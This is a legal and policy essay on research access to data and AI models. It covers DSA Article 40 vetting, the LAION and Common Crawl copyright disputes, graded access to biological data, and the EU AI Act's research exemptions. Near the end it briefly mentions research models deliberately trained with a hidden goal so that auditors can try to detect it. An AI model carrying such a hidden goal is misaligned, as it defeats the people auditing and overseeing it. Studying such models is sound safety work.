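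Some of the faults were procedural. The team could not prove its members worked at universities because it submitted the documents in a language the Irish regulator did not accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start. They still support strict vetting, because the data can expose serious weaknesses in European society.

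Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had obtained any data. Regulators had still not approved an application by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk.

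The public-data route has a different weakness, because the platform itself decides who qualifies. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act. Among other things, the Commission found that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas to keep researchers out, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Unlike a public authority, even a slow one, a company that may be embarrassed by the results has a reason to interpret the conditions narrowly.

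### Whether these conditions would have stopped Kogan

A regulator would have had to refuse Kogan's GSR project under Article 40 if he had described it truthfully. He would have met the first condition, since he had a university post. But a political consultancy was paying for the work and would receive the results, so he was not independent from commercial interests. The project was meant to profile voters for campaigns, not to study systemic risks. GSR also planned to license its scores to SCL rather than publish them.

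A dishonest application would have been harder to catch. Suppose Kogan had applied in the name of his laboratory, declared himself independent and left out SCL. The application could have looked like his earlier academic work, and the regulator might have believed it. Limits on what he could do with the data would then have mattered more than his declarations. In a secure system, he could have studied "likes" and personality, but he could not have removed names and matched them to voter records without breaking the system's controls. The access records would also have shown who opened the data, which the ICO struggled to establish years later.

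These limits would not have kept the method from Cambridge Analytica. The company became interested because Cambridge academics had published their finding that "likes" could predict personality. Article 40 requires researchers to publish their results, so a company can read them and apply the method to data it gets elsewhere. This is a reasonable risk to accept for public knowledge, but it means the rule can protect a dataset much better than it can control what people learn from the data.

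Kogan got the data as an app developer, so he would not have needed to apply under Article 40, which sets conditions only for researchers who use it to get access. Facebook stopped that kind of collection by changing its rules for every developer. A strict test for researchers does little good if a company can get the same data more easily as a customer or business partner.

### Objections to the vetting procedure

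The procedure is slow for research on current events. If a platform changes how it recommends political posts a week before an election, a team that applies the same day may wait about four months for a decision, and longer if the platform objects. The team must apply separately for each platform, and a doctoral student who joins after approval needs a new application. Some of the delay is probably because the system is new and the first applicants had little guidance. But one national regulator handles most of the work, and that will not change with experience.

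The affiliation condition also excludes people who could do useful work. Independent researchers and journalists can request public data, but they can't get internal data unless a qualifying organisation takes them on. Kogan would have met this condition through his university post, while most of the journalists whose reports alerted Facebook to the misuse in 2015 would not. The condition does give the regulator an institution to hold responsible if data leaks, which it might not have with a freelance journalist. But a regulator could get much of the same protection by requiring everyone to work in a secure system, whatever their affiliation.

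The third objection is that applicants report their own funding and interests. The regulation lets officials accept a signed declaration as proof of independence and doesn't require them to inspect contracts or accounts. The refusal of Goanta and Iamnitchi's application suggests that the Irish regulator wants more than a bare statement, but a longer statement can also be false. Some support may not look like project funding. Witnesses told the ICO that Facebook had paid for academics' travel and that many of them later went to work for the company. A researcher who advises a company on an unrelated matter could also honestly sign a declaration that covers only interests relevant to the project.

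Officials could ask for the funding contracts and require each funder to confirm in writing that it will get no private access to the data or results. They could also check a random sample of declarations, as the 2026 American policy on pathogen research allows. These checks would add work to an already slow procedure, so it would make sense to start with projects that receive company money or request the most sensitive data.

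## Open datasets: LAION, Common Crawl and the EU copyright exceptions

Open datasets are shared with everyone, unlike platform data obtained under Article 40, which researchers may not share outside their approved team. The people who build open datasets sometimes copy the material under copyright rules that favour research. A company can then train a commercial product on the dataset without collecting anything itself.

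The technology writer Andy Baio criticised this practice in *AI Data Laundering* (2022). His main example was Meta, which trained a video generator on clips that Oxford researchers had collected from a stock agency and Microsoft researchers had collected from YouTube. Baio argued that leaving collection and training to non-commercial bodies "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability" (reprinted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, 2022).

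Baio wrote that it was unclear whether training on copyrighted works infringed copyright, but that infringement would be harder to prove if a non-commercial body had done the work. His claim was more careful than the term "laundering", which suggests that someone obtained the data unlawfully.

### How LAION built its dataset, and who used it

LAION is a non-profit association based in Hamburg. Its founders met on 7 July 2021, according to a later court judgment, LG Hamburg (2024). Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they made it:

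1. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out images that had "alt text", a description meant for people who can't see the picture.
2. About 300 small cloud computers, running in parallel, downloaded the images.
3. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scored how well each image matched its caption. The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.
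4. Software scored the remaining pairs for likely pornography and watermarks. The team then published the links, captions and scores, but not the images.

The builders included researchers from German and American universities and from the Jülich supercomputing centre, and they trained test models on the centre's public supercomputer. Baio reported that Stability AI, a London start-up, had paid for much of LAION's computing time. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that grew out of university research in Munich and was trained on parts of LAION-5B. The company also sold access to it. Google researchers trained their own image generator, Imagen, partly on an earlier LAION dataset.

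Schuhmann and colleagues "strongly recommend" using LAION-5B in its current form only for academic research. But LAION's licence didn't include that limit, so companies were free to ignore the advice. Their paper also lists Stable Diffusion among the successful uses of the dataset.

Stability AI helped pay for a research dataset and then built a product on it, but this doesn't show that the company directed LAION's work. LAION's researchers had a good reason of their own to build the dataset. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs that nobody outside OpenAI could examine, and LAION's researchers wanted universities to be able to do the same kind of research.

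### The abuse images found in 2023

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. Because David Thiel, who did the research, could not lawfully collect such images, he used LAION's pornography scores to choose suspicious links and had specialist services compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them.

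That is roughly one entry in 1.8 million, but each confirmed entry linked to a record of a crime against a child. LAION had tried to filter out illegal images, and Schuhmann and colleagues had warned that automatic filters would miss some. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and the Stanford researchers.

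The withdrawal couldn't remove copies of the list and images that people had already downloaded, or change the models they had trained. Copyright exceptions only permit copying that copyright would otherwise forbid, and don't require anyone to check a dataset for dangerous or illegal content before releasing it. An AI research exemption that covers datasets would need to add that duty.

### Common Crawl and the news publishers

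Common Crawl, whose archive LAION started from, is an American non-profit that has copied web pages since 2008. It publishes a new snapshot about once a month, and recent ones hold around 3 billion pages. Unlike LAION, which publishes links to images, Common Crawl distributes copies of the pages' text.

On 4 November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of paywalled news articles. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon had used the archive to train models, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Many news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then run a program that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's software doesn't run that program, so it saves the full text. Reisner also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common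 Crawl $250,000 in 2023.

Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), which called several of the article's claims false and misleading, including the accusation that Common Crawl had lied to publishers. The post defends the archive under fair use, the flexible American rule that allows some copying without permission. Common Crawl therefore doesn't depend on the EU's research exception as LAION does.

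*The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and a spokesperson said in November that Common Crawl had done so. Reisner still found many of them. The newspaper then said it understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of its content and was working on the rest, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Common Crawl says it has made requested changes "to the extent technically possible". Even complete deletion would not remove the articles from old snapshots that companies had already downloaded.

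### Articles 3 and 4 of the copyright directive

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse digital works for patterns, trends and other information. Mining usually involves copying each work, which normally requires the owner's permission. Article 3 lifts that requirement for research organisations, and Article 4 lifts it for everyone, on stricter terms.

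| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as museums | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes, in machine-readable form for works online |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |
| How long may copies be kept? | As long as research needs them, including to check results | As long as the mining needs them |

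A company could gain from working through a university when a copyright holder has opted out of data mining. If a photographer has not opted out, the company can rely on Article 4 and copy the photographs itself. If a newspaper has opted out properly, the company may not copy its articles for mining, but a university with lawful access still may. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, even for the open-source models it exempts from other paperwork.

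### The test of preferential access

A company could try to get Article 3's better terms by setting up a non-profit institute, choosing its board and taking its datasets a year before anyone else. Article 2's definition of a research organisation addresses this. The organisation's main goal must be research, or education that includes research. It must also either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It doesn't qualify if a company with "decisive influence" over it can enjoy preferential access to its results. The directive's preamble gives the example of a company that has this influence as a shareholder or member.

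This is an anti-avoidance rule because it depends on who controls the institute and who benefits. It does not restrict ordinary sponsored research, and the preamble expressly allows universities to use the exception in partnerships with companies.

The rule applies only when the same company has both decisive influence and preferential access. An institute that a company controls can qualify if it publishes everything to everyone on the same day, even if the company chose the data to suit its next product. An independent laboratory can also qualify while selling one company access six months early, since a customer doesn't necessarily have decisive influence.

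Equal access can also favour large companies. Anyone may download 5.85 billion links, but few people can afford to fetch the images and train a large model on them. A company that knows what an institute plans to publish can also have its computers ready, even if it receives no files early.

### Kneschke v. LAION at first instance

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found "heaps" of his pictures in a LAION dataset in April 2023 and asked for their removal. LAION replied that it held only links, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). The published dataset did link to the pictures rather than contain them, but LAION had downloaded the pictures to check their captions. Kneschke sued over one of those downloads, a watermarked preview from a picture agency whose terms prohibited bots.

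The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission but held that section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 3, allowed the copying. The court reasoned that building a dataset is a basic step towards later research, even if it may not produce knowledge in itself. LAION had published the dataset free of charge, so researchers could use it.

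The court also found that LAION had no commercial purpose, because it published the dataset for free. It looked at the activity itself and treated the organisation's structure and funding as irrelevant. Companies might train on the dataset later, but that didn't make LAION's own work commercial. The outcome might have been different if LAION had built the dataset to develop its own product, but Kneschke hadn't argued this.

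IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) explains that Kneschke also argued that LAION's ties to companies disqualified it. He pointed out that one company employed a LAION co-founder as head of machine learning operations and another LAION member as a research scientist, and added that the company had financed the dataset. The court found that employing two LAION members didn't prove the company had decisive influence over LAION, and that Kneschke had not even claimed the company got the dataset early.

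Kneschke had better evidence of early access for a different company. In a 2021 chat, a LAION co-founder had allegedly agreed to give it an early look at a smaller dataset in return for $5,000. The court didn't decide whether the chat meant this, or whether a promise of early access would be enough. Nobody had shown that this company had decisive influence over LAION, and the staff ties were with other firms. Even if Kneschke was right about both companies, his evidence showed possible influence by one and possible early access for another, and the rule requires the same company to have both.

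The court also put the burden of proof on Kneschke, because German law words the rule as an exception to the research exemption, whereas the directive makes the same condition part of the definition of a research organisation. This wording matters a great deal in practice, since a photographer can't see a non-profit's funding contracts or private messages. The court would have had much more evidence if LAION had been required to disclose any early access and, like applicants under Article 40, its funding.

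### The appeal

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. In its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court classified building the dataset as applied research. It held that possible use by commercial providers did not change this, because no private company had decisive influence over LAION. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a later court announcement, the judgment added that an open-source approach naturally makes results available to everyone, including companies.

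The appeal judges went further than the first court. They treated the later use of the dataset for AI training as research too, as Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* notes, and held that LAION could also rely on the general exception, Article 4. The first court had doubted that Article 4 applied because of the agency's ban on bots. The appeal judges held that it did because the ban was in ordinary language and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could read and interpret it. The case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that the ban didn't mention text and data mining by name, so a program would have had to work out that it applied.

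Under the reasoning in the court's second holding, a company could have made the same copy in 2021, so the research exemption is less important to the result. That reasoning may not help a company today, because current models can easily read a website's terms. The first court had already leaned towards accepting plain-language opt-outs, reasoning that AI developers should use their own technology to respect them.

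Kneschke gets no payment either. The appeal court said this was because the legislature chose to exempt such uses from payment, according to heise online's *AI Training*.

The courts were right, I think, to treat LAION's copying separately from what companies did later.

LAION's dataset contains links to images, so a company that trains on it in the EU has to download the images itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. That will usually be Article 4, which lets rightsholders opt out. LAION's exemption doesn't cover the company's downloads, but the company still gets LAION's work of finding, matching and filtering the images for free.

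### The Federal Court of Justice and the EU court

Kneschke took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said that the court would have to send any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

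Preiss reported after the hearing that the German court seemed ready to refer the case (*Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, 2026). The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish (*Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). Until then, the latest judgment in the case is the Hamburg appeal ruling, which isn't final.

Other courts are considering the next step, training itself. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the general mining exception covers copies made while preparing training data but not those made while training the model. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

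Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU court, took nearly the opposite view in his opinion of 3 November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he thought that Article 4 normally permits training on protected works if the developer has lawful access and doesn't use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible in that case.

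If the EU court agrees with Szpunar, companies will have less reason to work through research bodies, except to reach works whose owners have opted out. For those works, a finished model would be more useful to a company than a list of links. A university might train an image generator on a million opted-out photographs under Article 3 and publish it. A company could then build a product on the model without downloading any of the photographs. The Hamburg ruling doesn't settle whether that would be lawful. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) points out that the ruling covers building a dataset, not training generative AI on one. The Munich court treated song lyrics memorised by a model as copies, so a published model might itself infringe copyright.

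Legislators could address this by attaching duties to the later commercial use. Ostendorff (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht*, proposes rewriting section 60d to cover open training datasets and adding compensation to the general exception. Researchers could then keep working while companies paid for the works they used. The European Commission is reviewing the directive.

### Why outsiders need open data

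Thiel could search LAION-5B for abuse images, and Kneschke could find his photographs in it, only because LAION had published the dataset. A company that keeps its training data secret may have the same problems, or worse ones, without outsiders knowing. Schuhmann and colleagues presented LAION-5B's release as the research community's first chance to audit a dataset of this size.

Open data also lets researchers check how a model got its abilities. LAION's team trained its own versions of CLIP on 400 million public image-text pairs, and these models matched or came close to OpenAI's originals on a range of tests. Other researchers could then change the data and see how that affected the model, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's private dataset.

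Openness made the audit possible but didn't ensure that anyone did it in time. LAION-5B had been public for well over a year before Thiel reported the abuse images. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that open-source AI systems should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed ones, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict criteria. For datasets, those criteria could include a search for known illegal images before release and a working procedure for removals, neither of which would hinder auditors.

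### Graded access to biological data

Some data is hazardous because of what a model can learn from it. Biological models learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and they can help design new proteins or even whole viruses. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, the DNA model it released in 2025. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viruses that infect humans, which they could do because the model and the virus sequences were both public.

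In February 2026 a group of scientists proposed in the journal *Science* that biological data should have security levels, like the safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open to everyone. The strictest levels would cover data from which a model could learn what makes a virus dangerous to people, such as measurements of how mutations affect its spread. To use that data, researchers would have to show who they are and why they need it, and work in a secure computing system.

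Under a scheme like this, a university post would not be enough to qualify, and company employees could qualify too. A vaccine company's virologist with a secure system might get access that a university economist would not. The United States already licenses work with the germs on its select agent list in a similar way. The scheme would be hardest on small universities and laboratories in poorer countries, which may be unable to afford secure systems of their own. A shared public system would help them, as well as independent testers who need hazardous data to find out what a model can do.

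Under the EU's preferential-access test, equal access for everyone is a sign that no company has captured the research. That is reasonable for photographs, but the test would give the wrong result for measurements of what makes a virus spread, which are dangerous to publish to everyone. To prevent both problems, a drafter would have to restrict who may use the data and separately stop any one company from getting it on better terms than other qualified users.

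The restrictions would also have to cover models trained on the data. Otherwise, a researcher could follow every rule inside the secure system and then publish a model that had learned the restricted information. The American policy of July 2026 would not generally prevent this, because its ban excludes most purely computational research. Data that is already public is even harder to control, since anyone may have a copy, so graded access is most useful for measurements that laboratories have not yet published.

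## The EU AI Act's two research exemptions

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI made and used only for science, and Article 2(8) exempts work on any AI before its release or first use. A company qualifies for either on the same terms as a university, whereas the EU's copyright exception for scientific research covers only certain kinds of organisation.

A company therefore gains little by sending its research through a university. It can more easily misuse these exemptions by relabelling ordinary business use of a model as research or unfinished development.

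### What each article exempts

Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model, and its output, if its developers both made it and brought it into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". (A system is a model combined with other parts, such as a user interface.) The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* tells the university's researchers that both its making and its use must meet this test, so a tool already on the market doesn't qualify.

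Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption depends on the stage the work has reached, so it applies even if the developer openly intends to sell the result.

Recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, help courts interpret it but don't bind them. Recital 25 (reprinted on the website AI Act Explorer) confirms that Article 2(8) covers "product-oriented" research. It adds that the developer must comply with the Act once that research leads to a product, and that any other AI system stays under the Act even if researchers use it. Recital 109 deals with general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) explains that the duties of these models'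 providers do not extend to people who develop or use the models for scientific research.

Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, apply Article 2(6) to medical examples:

| Case | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory | Yes | Both the making and the use are scientific |
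| A hospital's research unit builds a system to diagnose lung cancer and uses it in routine care | No | Doctors use it to treat patients |
| A university buys a company's lung cancer system and uses it only for research | No | The company did not make it solely for research |
| Developers start a melanoma detector for patients, change their minds and use it only for research | Unclear | The purpose changed during development |

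The university that buys the lung cancer system loses less than it seems to, because the company that sold it owes most of the duties. The melanoma case is more awkward because, on a literal reading, a team that began with a commercial idea can never qualify for the exemption, however scientific its work later becomes. Meszaros and colleagues think that would be illogical. They also point out that EU law has no common definition of "scientific research", so officials have little guidance when a team's purpose is in dispute.

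### Where the exemptions end

Both exemptions depend on two terms from EU product law. Placing a system or model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free of charge. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, either to a customer or for the developer's "own use", for the purpose the developer intended.

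These definitions prevent companies from misusing the exemptions in some ways. If a company pays a university to build a tool that ranks job applicants, nobody has duties under the Act while the university develops it in the laboratory. But when the company starts selling the tool under its own name, the company becomes the "provider", which has most of the Act's duties, because the definition includes anyone who has a system developed for them.

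The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying a system out temporarily, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. A developer testing a high-risk system this way, such as a diagnostic tool, must follow the Act's procedure, which includes a testing plan, approval from the authorities and the consent of the people involved. Alternatively, the developer can test in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the trial.

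It is less clear whether the exemption covers a system that watches the real world without acting on it. Meszaros and colleagues describe a device that records conversations between doctors and patients in hospital and sends them to a laboratory, where developers test the system's diagnoses. No doctor sees the results. Meszaros and colleagues think this may still count as real-world testing, because the system is doing what its developers made it to do. If the device only checked whether the microphone and data link worked, it could probably stay within the exemption.

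Meszaros and colleagues also list hypothetical ways a developer might try to get round the rule. A developer could divide a diagnostic product into three systems, seek approval to test only the one that prepares the images, and quietly use the live data to test the other two in the laboratory. It could also hire a company in India to test the product on patients there. They expect such schemes to fail where people in the EU are affected, because the Act applies wherever the developer is based. A trial that affects only patients in India might well fall outside the Act, although the finished product would have to comply before anyone could sell it in Europe.

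### Regulatory arbitrage and mixed projects

In a 2023 paper, Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, asked whether the research exemption in the draft Act was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", meaning a way to avoid stricter rules by exploiting gaps or unclear wording. She argued that the drafters had failed to recognise how complex research had become, with public and private bodies from several disciplines working together, according to *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of her seminar on the paper.

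*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the older term "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking the law. It sorts the ways companies might do this under the AI Act into three tiers. The first concerns the Act's scope and includes the research exemptions.

Joint projects are the hardest to classify. Suppose a university and an imaging company train a system together on 200,000 scans, the university to study how tumours grow and the company to develop a diagnostic tool it hopes to sell. Article 2(6) probably doesn't apply, because science is not the sole purpose. The company can still rely on Article 2(8) until it sells the tool, and it expected to comply at that point anyway. The university has a bigger problem, because if it uses the finished system in its own studies for several years, it may be putting a product-oriented system into service without an exemption.

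Wernick and Meding cite the legal scholar Michèle Finck, who examined the exemptions in 2025 and considers Article 2(6) precarious in practice. They add that researchers can't easily foresee when a project will move from science to product development, particularly if a company is a partner. Researchers can't always avoid such partnerships. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require them, even for work with no clear application.

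It is also unclear whether a model made purely for science loses its exemption retroactively if someone later finds a commercial use for it. Recital 25 suggests that it doesn't, because the duty to comply begins when a product reaches the market or enters service. But the provider of a high-risk system must then document its design choices and data, which may be impossible if the research team kept poor records. Companies that expect to sell a system therefore have to plan for compliance during the research, but a university that never expected to sell anything may not have done so.

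Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, say the exemptions rest on an outdated split between commercial and non-commercial research. That criticism fits Article 2(6) much better than Article 2(8), which lets companies develop commercial products freely. On the evidence so far, Colonna's worry about arbitrage is stronger for systems that a company never sells than for products it eventually releases, which become subject to the Act's duties on release.

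### Whether publishing a model ends the exemption

Some researchers have the opposite complaint, that the Act covers ordinary academic work. Major machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models with their papers. Wernick and Meding argue that uploading a model to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face may count as placing it on the market, in which case Article 2(8) would no longer apply. Article 2(6) might not help either, because it refers to systems "put into service" but not to systems placed on the market. Meszaros and colleagues read Article 2(6) more broadly and treat release solely for research as exempt too.

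One of Wernick and Meding's examples is a 2021 paper in which Michal Kosinski reported that facial recognition software could predict people's political orientation from their photographs. The Act now bans systems that infer political opinions from biometric data. A scientist who repeated the study today in a closed laboratory could probably rely on Article 2(6). But if the scientist put a demonstration online for visitors to upload photographs, that could count as supplying a banned system, for which fines can reach €35 million.

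Another example is Bloom, a language model that hundreds of researchers built together and published in 2022. It can write and translate text in dozens of languages, so it is arguably a general-purpose model. Once such a model is on the market, its provider must meet documentation and copyright requirements, even if the provider is a group of academics with no compliance staff.

The best objection to Wernick and Meding's argument is that supply counts only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the European Commission's guide to EU product rules, this depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies products and what they intend. Occasional supply by a charity or hobbyist normally doesn't count. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety and expressly covers public bodies, so courts should read "commercial" broadly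 enough to include professional work by a university.

Wernick and Meding show that a university can be a provider, which few people would dispute, but not that every upload is commercial. A doctoral student who posts one model with a paper has a good case for staying outside the Act, while a university institute that regularly releases models for its industrial partners has a much weaker one. Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely priority for enforcement, and worry more that cautious university lawyers will stop researchers from publishing work that the Act would allow.

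They suggest that researchers could reduce the risk by publishing only the model, since the high-risk rules apply to complete systems, or by stating that the model is intended only for scientific research. The second suggestion is less useful for general-purpose models, because a research-only licence disqualifies the developer from a separate exemption for open-source models.

### A company's internal use of an unreleased model

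OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). The paper also cites a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found in early 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. A company that uses an unreleased model to help build the next one could try to describe the whole activity as research.

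Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that published an earlier version of his analysis in December 2025. He calls the Act's application to internal use an open question but finds several arguments for it. The most persuasive one goes as follows:

1. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use" in the EU, so a sale isn't necessary.
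2. To make a general-purpose model useful to its staff, the company usually builds it into a system with access to tools, code and computing power.
3. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The Act's duties for general-purpose models then apply, along with any duties for the system.

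On this reading, Article 2(8) doesn't help the company, because it covers only the time before a system enters service, inside or outside the company.

The third step matters most. A coding assistant is not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so a company that uses one would have few duties under the rules for systems alone. The heavier duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk of a large-scale catastrophe, come from the rules for general-purpose models. Those duties apply to the internal model mainly because of a recital, which isn't binding.

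A company that wanted to stay outside the Act would rely on the binding text. Article 2(1) covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and the Act's definition of such a model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. The company could also cite Recital 97, under which the duties should not apply if a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The company could argue that a model that helps its engineers run experiments fits this description exactly.

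That argument is serious when a few researchers use the model occasionally, but much weaker when the model writes most of the code in the company's next product, because the company would struggle to call that work inessential. Pistillo also points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

The company might instead argue that its work is scientific research under Article 2(6). Kwon and Casper reject this argument when the model speeds up commercial development, because they consider that product-oriented research. The company's best reply is that a new way of training neural networks is a scientific discovery no matter who makes it, and that Article 2(6) doesn't exclude companies. Wernick and Meding note that some commentators would accept work by a corporate research unit such as Google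 Health as scientific in certain circumstances.

Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to tell the two kinds of research apart. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it has a separate category for research aimed at products and processes, so both scale and purpose matter. By analogy, Article 2(6) might cover a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies, or a "model organism", which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so they can study it. It would not cover work to fix weaknesses in a company's current products or make its chips run more efficiently.

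The analogy is useful but imperfect. Pistillo concedes that some pure science projects are enormous, such as CERN's particle collider, so a large project isn't necessarily commercial. Purpose is just as hard to judge, because a company can publish a new learning method as basic research and use it in its next product a year later.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and plans to sell it in September. In April, 50 engineers in its Paris office start using the model every day to write code for its successor. Article 2(8) covers the training and the laboratory tests, but it probably stops applying in April, because the engineers are then using the system for the company's own business. Article 2(6) doesn't apply either, because the company made the model to sell. If a separate team trains a small model with a hidden goal, only to see whether auditors can find it, that model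 probably qualifies under Article 2(6).

If the engineers work only in San Francisco, the company has a better argument. But the Act covers a system outside the EU if someone uses its output in the EU, which might happen if the engineers share the results with colleagues in Paris. How far that provision extends is also unsettled.

Enforcement would be difficult even if Pistillo's reading is right. Kwon and Casper examined the code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. The code requires a detailed report when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and notice of any serious incident. A model can also move gradually from experiments into daily work, with no clear moment of deployment. The company in the example could describe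 the engineers' work in April as testing, and regulators would have little evidence to the contrary.

### The separate relief for open-source models

The Act also exempts developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. This applies whether or not the developers do research. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model, and publish its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its architecture and information about its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

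Developers lose this relief if the model poses systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. A frontier company therefore can't avoid the strictest duties by giving its best model away. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Bloom's training took far fewer operations.

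A developer of an open-source model also loses the relief by making money from access to it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which EUbusiness summarises, monetisation includes charging for access, requiring users to buy technical support, and requiring personal data in exchange for access. Optional paid services don't count if people can use the model fully without them. A company can therefore give away a model, sell a more advanced version, and keep the relief for the free one.

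A licence limited to research doesn't qualify for the open-source relief, as Wernick and Meding point out, although the guidelines allow some restrictions on dangerous uses. To keep the relief, a university therefore has to let companies use its model commercially instead of reserving it for scientists. The rule makes sense as a definition of open source, but it encourages universities to transfer their results to companies.

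A company that builds on an open model also avoids some duties of its own. Under the same guidelines, it generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its further training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If a university used 3 × 10^23 operations, the company could use up to 10^23 more without passing that threshold. It would still have to meet any duties that apply to its finished product, for instance if it used the model to rank job applicants. The threshold is easy to check, but a small amount of training could give the model a dangerous new ability without passing it.

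### The 2026 amendments and the promised guidance

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the main change was a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, to leave time for technical standards and other support. The delay gives universities longer to prepare but doesn't settle which of their projects are exempt. In its late 2025 proposal, the Commission recognised the need for guidance on both research exemptions but did not rewrite them. The final amendments also appear to leave their wording unchanged.

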